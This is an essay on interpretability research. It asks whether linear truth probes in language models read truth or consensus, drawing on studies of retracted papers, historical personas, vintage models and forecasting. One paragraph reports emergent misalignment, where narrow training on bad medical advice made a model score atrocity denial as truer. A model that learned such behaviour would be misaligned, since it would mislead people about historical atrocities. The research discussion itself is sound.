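Experts and the public differ in how they write as well as in what they believe. If the true statements in a dataset come from textbooks and the false ones from online forums, a probe may detect technical vocabulary instead of truth.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested how much wording affects probes on expert-labelled questions. They took 500 questions from American medical licensing exams, each with the correct answer and one wrong one, and had a language model rewrite them in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. They then trained probes on the textbook versions in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.775 on new questions in the textbook style and about 0.095 lower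 in the other styles. Testing on unfamiliar medical specialties lowered it by only 0.03.

The probes therefore still worked fairly well when the vocabulary changed. But the correct and incorrect answers always had the same style, so style could never help a probe tell them apart in training. The experiment doesn't show what a probe would learn if true answers were consistently more technical. A researcher can keep style from predicting truth by rewriting every statement, true or false, in both technical and everyday language.

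The probes did much worse on an Indian medical entrance exam, where AUROC fell by 0.21 on average, to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the American format made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. Those answers may appeal more to people with partial knowledge, in which case a probe that relied on plausibility would do poorly on them. Nobody has surveyed lay people on either exam, so there are no C labels to test this with.

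Differences in question difficulty can also be mistaken for an effect of public opinion. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered 68% of anatomy questions correctly, and a nonlinear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84. On abstract algebra, the model's accuracy was 34% and the probe's AUROC was 0.61. If the statements on which experts and the public disagree are mostly hard and those on which they agree are mostly easy, a probe could do worse on the first group simply because the model doesn't know the answers, and a researcher might blame public opinion. Difficulty may even be detectable in the activations before the model answers, since *No Answer Needed* (2025) trains linear probes to predict from the question alone whether a model will get it right. Pairing every question with both a true and a false answer prevents difficulty from predicting T. The researcher should also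 keep only questions that the model can answer, so that ignorance isn't mistaken for deference to the public.

When a statement names its source, the source's prestige can affect how a model judges it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) asked six language models to rate the credibility of meaningless statements attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New Age language, the models mostly found the spiritual leader more credible, although people in an earlier study had preferred the scientist. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", the models mostly favoured the physicist. Because the statements were meaningless, the ratings came entirely from the speaker's role and the vocabulary. A dataset should therefore leave out phrases such as "doctors say" and "many people think".

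### Do the facts cause expert belief?

A probe that passes all of these tests agrees with specialists on questions that most people get wrong, even when the statements are in plain language and name no sources. But it may still be detecting what specialists say rather than what is true. Textbooks, journals and encyclopedias contain a lot of expert opinion, so a feature that represents it would help a model predict those texts.

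One reply is that it hardly matters whether a probe detects truth or expert opinion, because the facts cause experts' beliefs. Toxicologists think genetically modified food is safe because they tested it and found no harm. If they had found harm, they would have reached a different conclusion, and a model trained on their work would have learned that conclusion instead. On this view, a probe for expert opinion detects truth indirectly.

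The reply's reason for treating expert opinion as good evidence also applies to public opinion. Most people believe that Paris is in France because it is, and we still want to distinguish a probe for their opinion from a probe for truth. Experts differ from the public in how often the facts cause their beliefs. Some questions also have no expert answer. On those questions, a feature for expert opinion has nothing to represent, but a model might still have worked out the truth.

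A researcher can begin by asking the model about both public and expert opinion. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025), models were asked whether they agreed with various statements and whether most people would, and the two answers differed in only about 10% of cases. A researcher could also ask "Would most specialists agree?" to find statements on which a model's own answer differs from its estimate of expert opinion. Such statements are probably rare, but a dataset needs them to separate the two.

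### Retracted findings

When a scientist fabricates data and other specialists accept the result, their belief comes from the fabrication rather than the facts. Retracted papers may therefore be a source of statements that experts were wrong about. Long-superseded theories are another, but modern textbooks describe those as mistakes.

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) collects 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Paul and colleagues used a language model to turn the claims into questions, with the retracted papers' answers marked as correct. Llama 3 8B gave exactly those answers to 85% of one set of questions and 76% of another. OLMo 3 7B scored slightly higher, but its score is inflated because Paul and colleagues had used OLMo's answers to choose the questions. Many of the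 questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of both models' scores.

Language models may not have learned that anything is wrong with retracted papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models on 161 high-profile retracted articles. Given the title and abstract, the models classified the article as not retracted in 82 to 88% of cases.

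Neither study trained probes, and missing information about a retraction limits what a probe could show. If a model has learned a fraudulent claim but no objection to it, a probe for expert opinion and a probe that accurately reads what the model represents as true should both score the claim as true. If the model has also learned about the retraction, it has probably learned that specialists now reject the claim, and both probes should give a low score. A high score on a fraudulent claim would still count against the reply that following experts amounts to following the facts, because the probe would have reproduced the experts' error.

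Claims that specialists kept repeating after other laboratories failed to reproduce them would be more useful. A model trained on papers that repeat such a claim and papers that report the failed replications might represent the claim as false while also representing that most specialists accept it. A low probe score would then be some evidence that the model has a feature for truth distinct from its representation of expert opinion. The researcher would first have to check that the model can report the failed replications and still predicts that most specialists accept the claim.

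A retracted claim isn't necessarily false, so researchers would have to choose claims carefully. A well-known 2006 paper in *Nature* reported that a protein assembly in the brain impairs memory. The journal retracted it in 2024 over manipulated images, but the paper's senior author maintained that the conclusion still held. Many retractions also have nothing to do with false results. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices and identified only 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. It paired 800 of these with genuine papers from the same journal and year, nearly always on the same topic. These pairs would be a good starting point for a balanced dataset. Researchers would still have to restate each claim in a uniform style, in case fraudulent authors write differently, and find independent evidence, usually from other specialists, that the fraudulent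 papers' claims are false.

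## Beliefs of past eras and models trained only on old text

Superseded theories, such as the aether or the idea that foul air causes cholera, provide many more examples of expert error than retracted papers do. Researchers can test a modern model on these errors, although its training text also contains the corrections. Or they can train a new model only on old text, in which the errors are still the majority view.

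### Eight kinds of historical statement

Sturgeon and colleagues tested modern models with 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people and five were types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. Their dataset covers the four combinations of truth and belief and has four further categories. The table illustrates all eight for Darwin in 1882. The aether example comes from the paper.

| Category | True? (T) | Would Darwin agree? (C) | Example |
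|---|---|---|---|
| Era-believed | 0 | 1 | The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. |
| Era-false | 0 | 0 | Whales are a kind of fish. |
| Era-true | 1 | 1 | Tiny animals build coral reefs. |
| Era-disbelieved | 1 | 0 | The Earth is more than four billion years old. |
| Modern-true | 1 | none | DNA carries genetic information. |
| Modern-false | 0 | none | The first Moon landing took place in 1989. |
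| Egregiously false | 0 | 0 | Horses lay eggs. |
| Time-independent | 1 | 1 | Ice is frozen water. |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements, which differ in what people of the era believed but not in whether they are true. The two modern categories have no consensus label because they cover topics, such as DNA, that someone like Darwin could not have had an opinion about.

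The probe learned from 800 true and 800 false statements in Marks and Tegmark's collection. Placing a statement in a chat format moves all of its scores up or down, and fine-tuning can do the same, so raw scores from different conditions are hard to compare. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore also put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (V − F)

Here s is the raw score, F is the model's average score for known false statements, and V is its average for known true ones. The rescaled score is 0 for an average falsehood and 1 for an average truth. For example, if F is −3 and V is 2, a raw score of −1 becomes 0.4.

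### How far role-play moves the probe

If a truth probe followed the opinions of the character the model was playing, having the model play Darwin should raise the score of the aether statement. To test this, Sturgeon and colleagues subtracted the change in the average score of era-false statements from the change for era-believed ones. The table shows this difference for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | What the researchers did | Gap in raw scores | Gap on the 0-to-1 scale |
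|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Described the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge | +0.86 | – |
| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further on 300 answers in character | +0.93 | −0.03 |
| Character training | Trained the model towards a written account of the character's worldview, then on self-descriptions in character | +0.56 | +0.20 |

Both kinds of statement lost points under prompting and fine-tuning. The raw gaps are positive because the era-believed statements lost fewer, so they do not mean that the era's beliefs began to look true. For fine-tuning, the gap disappears on the 0-to-1 scale with a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning raised the calibrated score of era-believed statements by only 0.05, to 0.43, while era-true statements scored 0.86.

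The models' behaviour fits these results. The researchers had each model assert a false belief of the era, then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Fine-tuned models defended 14% of these false claims, compared with 65% of the era's true beliefs. Character-trained models defended 62% of the false claims, so the deeper training changed both the models' answers and the probe's scores.

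A probe that followed the persona should also give low scores to truths that the era rejected. Under prompting and fine-tuning, these truths did not score significantly lower than era-true statements. This would be good evidence against persona-following, but the scores come from layer 30, where the probe performed at chance on chat-formatted statements in a separate check. At layer 56, character training lowered the scores of the rejected truths by 0.15 more than those of era-true statements, but only according to the retrained probe.

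The largest shift came not from a historical persona but from emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible by 0.28, but raised those of ordinary false statements by only 0.01. Few people accept Holocaust denial, and bad medical advice gives no evidence of how many do. A probe that tracked present-day majority opinion should therefore have scored the denials as it did before, unless the training also changed the model's estimate of that opinion. Asking the model what most people believe, before and after training, would help show whether it did. The test would work best on the denials, because praise for Stalin is partly a value judgement and has no clear truth label.

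### A direction for endorsement?

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that, inside the model, what a persona would endorse is a different property from truth, because the direction that separates era-believed from era-false statements is almost perpendicular to the truth probe's direction. This result is evidence that the truth probe is not an endorsement probe, but it is much weaker evidence that the model represents endorsement at all.

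Both kinds of statement are false, so truth doesn't help a classifier separate them. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and in a space that large most unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. A classifier for statements about medicine would probably also have a cosine close to zero with the truth probe. The paper calls the direction "era-endorsement" in one appendix and "era-topic" in another.

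A small cosine between two directions does not guarantee a small effect. If the cosine is 0.05, moving the activations 20 units along one direction moves them 1 unit along the other. Sturgeon and colleagues removed the era direction from the activations of character-trained models to check whether the gap between era-believed and era-false statements would survive. Most of it did, but it shrank by 39% on Llama and 22% on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, even though the era direction's cosine with the truth probe was only 0.04 to 0.06.

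Using the same sentences for different eras would make a stronger test. Most physicians accepted "Foul air causes cholera" in 1840 and rejected it by 1930, while "Microbes cause cholera" went from rejected to accepted. A researcher could put "The year is 1840" or "The year is 1930" before each sentence and train a probe on what physicians of that year believed. Neither the year nor the sentence alone predicts the label, and each sentence is equally true or false in both years. A linear probe could succeed on new topics only if the model had already combined the claim and the date into something like "physicians believed this then".

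Such a feature could still track present-day opinion rather than truth. Telling the two apart requires a model trained only on text written before the old belief was corrected.

### Three vintage models

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, described the largest they knew of. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM mostly on books in Harvard's library. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a smaller model on classical Chinese.

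| | talkie | TypewriterLM | Lüshi-1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 7.24 billion | 983 million |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens, English | 54 billion tokens, English | 1.28 billion characters, Chinese |
| Intended cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913 | 1840 |
| Examples of later material | Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 | Notes by a 1924 editor |

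All three teams checked the cutoff by measuring how well their model predicts descriptions of dated events. An event should be harder to predict if the training text never mentions it. Levine and colleagues tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Its surprisal, measured in bits per byte of text, rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on 2,344 events from Wikipedia and found that surprisal rose from 1.24 bits per byte before the cutoff to 1.60 after it. A modern Llama model's surprisal stayed roughly flat across the decades.

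Liu divided the model's surprise by that of a modern model, since some passages are hard for any model to predict. On annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, this ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The same calculation gave about 1.00 for modern general-purpose models. But surprise began rising gradually before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the training text end in 1820. The test therefore measures which sources the model was trained on, and 1840 is not a sharp boundary.

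### How later text gets in

Old documents often contain newer material, such as a modern editor's introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered talkie's training text with a classifier for anachronisms, but the model still learned about Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal, some details of the Second World War, and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced one of their leaks to a series on American mineral resources. The library catalogue dated the whole series by its first volume, from 1882, so volumes published after 1913 passed the filter. An earlier version of TypewriterLM had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789.

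Liu had a harder problem, because the Chinese collections give no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered modern material. Liu then had a language model classify 9,643 books from their titles and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that mentioned later reigns or scholars. A search for signs of later text that the cleaning had not checked for still found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, and 2,741 notes in one medical classic by its 1924 editor.

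None of Liu's tests on the model itself revealed this contamination. A model's average surprise can rise sharply on text from after its cutoff even if it has learned a few later facts, and a few facts are enough to spoil an experiment on a particular scientific claim.

To look for leaked facts from after the models' cutoffs, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events. TypewriterLM gave some correct information beyond the question for 0.6% of events after its cutoff, and the chat version of talkie did so for 0.9%. For earlier events, the rates were only 20.3% and 53.3%. If leaked events were as easy to recall as earlier ones, the leaked text would cover about 3% of later events for TypewriterLM and 2% for talkie. A few answers may also have been lucky guesses. For a dataset of scientific claims, it is safer to search the training text for each claim and for later terms such as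 "plate tectonics".

### Running a truth probe on old text

Nobody seems to have published a truth probe on any vintage model. The closest experiment is in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, where Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model on classical Chinese. They measured its perplexity, which is higher for less expected text, on 92 prompts about real historical events and 92 about invented ones. Perplexity averaged 31 for the real events and 75 for the invented ones. It was 133 when a real event gained an impossible detail, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying at his examination.

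This shows that the model had learned which people and events belong together. But the test measures likelihood, and the chroniclers who wrote the sources presumably believed that the real events happened, so truth and consensus agree. Chen and colleagues also did not date their training text, so the model has no known cutoff.

A probe experiment would start with statements that were true and generally accepted before the cutoff. Marks and Tegmark's list of cities would need editing, because Lahore, for example, was not in Pakistan in 1930. Talkie's chat version learned partly from the judgements of a modern Claude model, so the researcher should probe the version from before that training. The researcher would also need to check that the probe works on accepted facts at all, because these models recall few events.

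The consensus label is hard to set from the training cutoff alone. Talkie's text spans many decades, and *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the model may name either Herbert Hoover or James Buchanan as the current president, although their terms were some 70 years apart. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that talking to such a model does not establish what people of its period believed. Many people left no writing, and libraries did not keep everything. The most defensible label is the share of training documents that assert a claim and the share that deny it, recorded separately for specialists and for each decade.

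A researcher also needs to know what the model predicts its sources would assert, and comparing likelihoods may be the best way to find out. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Vintage models did best when the test compared the probabilities of authentic and unsuitable answers, but they did much worse than commercial models when they had to write their own answers.

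### Could the model have known about continental drift?

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. An English translation of his book appeared in 1924, and most American geologists rejected the theory. "The continents have moved apart" is therefore a true statement with a consensus label of 0 for American geologists in 1930. If a truth probe on talkie gives the statement a low score, the probe could be following majority opinion, or the model's training text could have contained too little evidence that Wegener was right.

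English text from before 1931 contained a fair amount of evidence for continental drift. Fossils of the same land animals and plants occur on both sides of the Atlantic, rock formations match across the ocean, and regions that are now hot have traces of ancient glaciers. The text also contained a serious objection, that no known force could push a continent through the ocean floor. The most persuasive evidence, from magnetic patterns in the seabed, came in the 1960s. A careful reader in 1930 could have favoured drift or reasonably doubted it.

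We can put a number on this. Let s be the chance that a model which represents truth separately from opinion would work out from its text that the continents had moved. Such a model gives the statement a low score with probability 1 − s, while a model that only tracks the majority does so almost every time. A low score therefore favours consensus tracking by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If s is 0.5, the factor is 2. If s is 0.2, the factor is only 1.25, although ten independent claims that all scored low would give a combined factor of about 9. If s is 0, the factor is 1, and the combined factor would stay at 1 however many claims scored low.

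For TypewriterLM, s is close to 0, because Wegener first presented the theory in German a year before the cutoff and English writers had hardly discussed it. For Lüshi-1840, s is effectively 0. Both models would probably treat the claim as false, but that would not be evidence for or against their probes tracking consensus.

Even talkie's s may be small, since a model can read evidence without being able to reason from it. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models programming problems with examples to learn from, and the only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. A researcher could estimate s directly by putting the fossil and rock evidence in the prompt without Wegener's conclusion, then checking whether the model assigns drift a higher probability.

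A high score would be more exciting but would need a different check. If the model had a 2% chance of working out the answer and a 3% chance of getting it from leaked text, a leak would be the more likely explanation. Text by Wegener's supporters could also raise the score, so the researcher would need to know how the probe scores other minority theories of the period that turned out to be false.

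The aether is a weak example for TypewriterLM. The model's sources may well discuss the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the Earth's motion through the aether. But Hendrik Lorentz had explained that result with a theory that kept the aether and made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity. A reader in 1913 could therefore have concluded that the aether was undetectable without concluding that it did not exist. The aether is more useful for comparing two kinds of consensus in talkie, since most physicists had abandoned it by 1930, while much of the older text still took it for granted.

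Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture, on text from the web. Running the same probe method on both models would keep the statements fixed while changing the majority opinion about them. But the evidence would change too, because geologists accepted continental drift largely because of the later measurements. A difference between the twins could therefore come from the change in opinion or the change in evidence.

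The best claims are therefore ones that had strong evidence before the training cutoff but were generally accepted only after it. John Snow's claim that contaminated water spreads cholera is a good candidate. In 1855 he reported 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 London houses supplied with sewage-contaminated water, compared with 37 per 10,000 houses in the same districts with cleaner water. Many medical authorities continued to blame foul air for another decade. London text up to 1860 would therefore include both Snow's evidence and a majority opinion against his conclusion.

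TimeCapsuleLLM, an existing model trained on London text from 1800 to 1875, comes close. But when Luo and colleagues tested it on 394 events from before its cutoff, it never gave both the right year and correct details. A low score for Snow's claim would therefore probably show only that the model had learned very little.

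## Events and findings later than the training data

Testing a model on events after its training cutoff may not separate truth from consensus. The training text doesn't state what happened, so the model can't repeat what people say about it. But the model can at most forecast these events from earlier evidence, and people forecast from the same evidence. A probe that works on later events may therefore be reading the model's own estimate of what happened or its estimate of what people expected.

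### What earlier text reveals

A model whose training text ends in December 2023 could infer that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris, because the International Olympic Committee chose the city in 2017. A truth probe should give that statement a high score, but so should a probe for public opinion, since people expected the Games to be held there.

Nobody could have predicted that a container ship would destroy the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in March 2024. Bridges rarely collapse, so a sensible forecast would have put the probability close to zero. A low probe score for the true statement would therefore not be evidence that the probe follows opinion. The usual truth probe also can't show that a model doesn't know something, because it places every statement somewhere between true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category,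 "neither", and uses artificial statements for things a model doesn't know. It suggests facts from after the training cutoff as a more natural test.

Facts that reverse an earlier belief seem more promising, because T and C differ on them. Sometimes, though, the belief was true until the world changed. Bashar al-Assad governed Syria in 2023 and lost power in December 2024. If a probe scores "Assad governs Syria" as true, the model is out of date, but it hasn't substituted opinion for truth. Adding a date to the statement removes the ambiguity, but the model still has to forecast.

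In other cases the belief was wrong all along. In February 2025, 17-year-old Hannah Cairo published a counterexample to the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture, a claim about the mathematics of waves that specialists widely believed. A strong enough model could have found the counterexample using only text from 2023. If it didn't, a truth probe and a consensus probe would probably both score the conjecture as true.

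The best items are therefore ones where earlier text supported a better forecast than people made, much as Snow's figures supported a better explanation of cholera than most physicians accepted. Such items may be uncommon. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked the model gpt-oss-120b for forecasts on 93 yes–no questions from after its cutoff. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Without any documents, the model scored 0.244, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its median score was much better, at 0.09, so it forecast many questions fairly well but was confidently wrong on others.

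### Forecasts as a measure of consensus

Later events have a clear advantage over misconceptions because people often record their expectations in advance. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents means they collectively give it about a 70% chance. Sites such as Metaculus collect probabilities from forecasters directly. The price or average forecast gives C as a percentage, and the outcome gives T. The group is the traders or forecasters on that site, whose views may differ from the public's.

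The consensus label should specify a date as well as a group. After a well-known event, everyone learns what happened, and consensus matches truth. A human simulator that predicted what people would say afterwards would have to forecast the event, and would give the same answer as a direct translator. These questions can therefore separate truth only from what people believed before the event. The price should date from around the model's cutoff, since later prices reflect news that the model has never seen.

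*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats the availability of human forecasts as a problem. Since May 2023, traders had been discussing whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, so a model could match their accuracy by copying their forecasts. The availability of these forecasts is useful for a consensus dataset, because a model whose training data includes the crowd's forecast probably represents it.

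### Separating price from outcome

Suppose a researcher collects 200 questions, 100 priced at 80 cents and 100 at 20 cents. The traders are well calibrated, meaning events happen as often as their prices imply. The researcher runs a truth probe on the statement that each event happened and averages the scores.

| | Event happened | Event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Price 0.8 | 0.74 (80 questions) | 0.66 (20 questions) |
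| Price 0.2 | 0.38 (20 questions) | 0.30 (80 questions) |

Events that happened score 0.30 higher on average than events that did not, and it would be easy to credit the whole difference to truth. But a probe that simply copied the price would have an AUROC of 0.80 against the outcomes. Regressing the score on both price and outcome separates their contributions:

score = 0.18 + 0.60 × price + 0.08 × outcome

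At a given price, events that happened score only 0.08 higher than events that did not. If scores in each cell have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on this difference is about 0.07, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The real margin is probably wider because the outcomes are not independent. As Paleka and colleagues point out, the answers to many political and economic questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 American election.

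The figure of 0.08 also has a useful interpretation. If s is the probe's score, q the price and T the outcome, and the crowd is calibrated, the coefficient on the outcome is

b = mean of s(T − q) / mean of q(1 − q)

The difference T − q is the crowd's error on each question, so the coefficient is positive only if the probe's scores help predict where the crowd was wrong. If the traders have already used everything the model learned, nothing in the activations can predict these errors, and the expected coefficient is zero for every probe, including a perfect truth probe. A coefficient of zero is therefore weak evidence that a probe follows consensus.

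Calibration alone does not guarantee a zero. If half of all events happen, a crowd that gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but a model could still add a great deal. The problem comes from crowds that are both calibrated and well informed, as good prediction markets often are.

There is some evidence that models can improve on market prices. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies prediction markets on whether someone will say a particular word at a public event, such as a company's earnings call. A language model received the market price along with news or transcripts of earlier calls, and produced an updated estimate. A mixture of the price and the model's estimate was more accurate than the price alone. Paleka and colleagues recommend that forecasting benchmarks measure this advantage over the crowd. A probe researcher could start with such a benchmark to find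 subjects on which the model improves the crowd's forecast.

### Questions the crowd got wrong

In the example, the traders favoured the wrong side on 40 of the 200 questions, and these are exactly the questions on which T and C disagree. Discarding the other 160 would bias the test, because it would select questions by their outcomes.

Suppose the model has the same evidence as the traders and uses it equally well, and a probe reads the resulting forecast perfectly. On the 40 upsets, the probe gives 0.8 to the events that did not happen and 0.2 to those that did. Its AUROC is 0, the same as a human simulator's, because the researcher kept only the questions on which good forecasters were unlucky. On the same upsets, the probe in the table would average 0.38 for the events that happened and 0.66 for those that did not, so it would look inverted too, although its coefficient on the outcome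 across all 200 questions is positive. Keeping only the questions that the model got right and the traders got wrong would create the opposite bias.

The researcher can avoid both biases by choosing questions before knowing the outcomes. One way is to ask the model for its own forecast and its estimate of the crowd's forecast, then keep the questions where the two differ by at least 20 percentage points. Regressing the probe's score on both forecasts then shows which one the score follows more closely. The researcher can still use the outcomes to check whether the model's own forecast contains any information.

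A single answer may be a poor measure of the model's forecast. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 outputs about each case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked them correctly in 80 to 95% of comparisons. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred belief, especially in the strongest models, so asking the model for a probability is a reasonable start.

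### Predicting unpublished experiments

With scientific results, a model is more likely to have information that the crowd lacks, because the relevant evidence may be spread over more papers than anyone can read. Researchers can also ask experts to forecast a result before the experts see it.

The largest test of this kind in social science is *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. It covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond under each condition and estimated the effects by comparing the simulated responses across conditions. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*,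 reported a correlation of 0.85 between the estimated and actual effects.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Its predictions still correlated highly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted by its cutoff, so it was not just recalling results. It overestimated the size of the effects. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, its correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

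These experiments are poorly suited to separating truth from consensus, because the correct answers are themselves facts about how people respond to surveys. A model feature that represents what people would say could supply much of the correct answer. Equal accuracy also doesn't show whether GPT-4 and the forecasters made the same mistakes. If they did, GPT-4's forecasts would add little information to the human ones.

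The model also has to be capable enough to make useful forecasts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

The difference between models and experts is clearer in neuroscience. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, they wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a substantially different result, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases". Models and experts had to identify the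 original.

The 15 models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 experts. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%. The correlation between which items were hard for a model and which were hard for the experts was only 0.15, compared with an average of 0.75 between two models. The models therefore seem unlikely to have simply reproduced the experts' intuitions.

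Luo, Rechardt and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared as preprints before the cutoff. Today's models could have trained on the published versions, so a researcher repeating the experiment should use newer abstracts.

Turning BrainBench into a probe dataset would also require controlling for likelihood and framing. The abstract with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, so the models' 81.4% score measures likelihood, and a truth probe would need to predict the results better than perplexity does. Some of the models' success may also come from how well each version of the abstract fits together, because scientists write the background after they know the result and may emphasise whatever makes it seem natural. The models did much worse when given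 only the altered sentences, so they were using the rest of the abstract, but this could reflect either an understanding of the science or cues in the framing.

The other change is to ask more experts about each item. The 171 experts gave 1,011 answers, or about five per abstract. As with GPQA, the majority of so few answers can easily be wrong by chance. This would happen on about 26% of items if all were equally hard. With 30 or more experts per item, the researcher could identify results that experts as a group really did not expect.

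### Reading forecasts from activations

These studies all tested models' outputs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) comes closest to the experiment a consensus researcher needs, because it trained probes on the activations of a model that makes forecasts. The probes recovered a better-calibrated measure of confidence than the probability in the model's output, and the forecast was largely fixed before the model began to reason in words. The activations therefore contain forecasts, and a researcher can look for them at the end of the question, but a well-calibrated forecast could still be the crowd's forecast.

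Activations can also contain estimates that a model's answers lack. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) prompted models to complete sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They trained a linear model on the activations to predict the correct figures, then tested it on counties in other states. The linear model was no more accurate than the models' own answers for common statistics such as population, but much more accurate for obscure ones such as the share of mortgages in serious arrears. This suggests that activations may contain a better forecast even when the written one is poor, although the study did not test forecasting, since its data predated the models' training cutoffs.

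A linear probe trained on the correct figures could also combine features for a county's wealth, age and region into an estimate that the language model never made. A probe trained on the outcomes of past events could do the same. Researchers should therefore train the probe on settled facts and keep later events for testing. No one appears to have done this and compared the probe's scores with a crowd's forecasts.

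### Leaks and uncertain cutoffs

A leak gives the model information that forecasters lacked, so it raises the coefficient on the outcome and makes the probe look like a truth probe. The leaked text also consists of people's statements about what happened, which this design is meant to exclude.

A developer's stated cutoff is unreliable because it may apply only to the main training text, while examples of users' preferences collected later can contain information about more recent events. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, normally responded that it had no information about a meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting. Using only events from after the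 model's release is safer, provided that later system prompts don't mention them.

Researchers can also check events individually. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model when each of 20 events happened and what it knew about them, and excluded the 12 that the model knew about reliably. Among the remaining eight, the model had no basis for judging 55 to 63% of the false claims about events such as the Baltimore bridge collapse, but only 17% of those about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy theories about the Forum predate the cutoff. Since GPT-4o's denials depended on what its prompt said about the cutoff, such questioning can catch some leaks but can't rule them out.

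Telling a model to ignore everything after an earlier date is a poor substitute for a real training cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a basic instruction of this kind given to Llama 3.3 70B worked on only 39% of questions where later events affected the answer indirectly. The best prompt raised this to 59%. Even when the answer is consistent with the earlier date, the later fact may still be present in the model's activations.

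Documents given to a model to help it forecast can also leak later information. El Lahib and colleagues searched for pages on 393 forecasting questions, using date filters to exclude anything from after each question opened. Google still returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did for 81% of the 389 it could handle. One article from 2016 had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023, which answered one of the questions. When gpt-oss-120b received pages with major leaks, its Brier score improved from 0.242 to 0.108. Using copies of web pages saved before the event would avoid most of these leaks.

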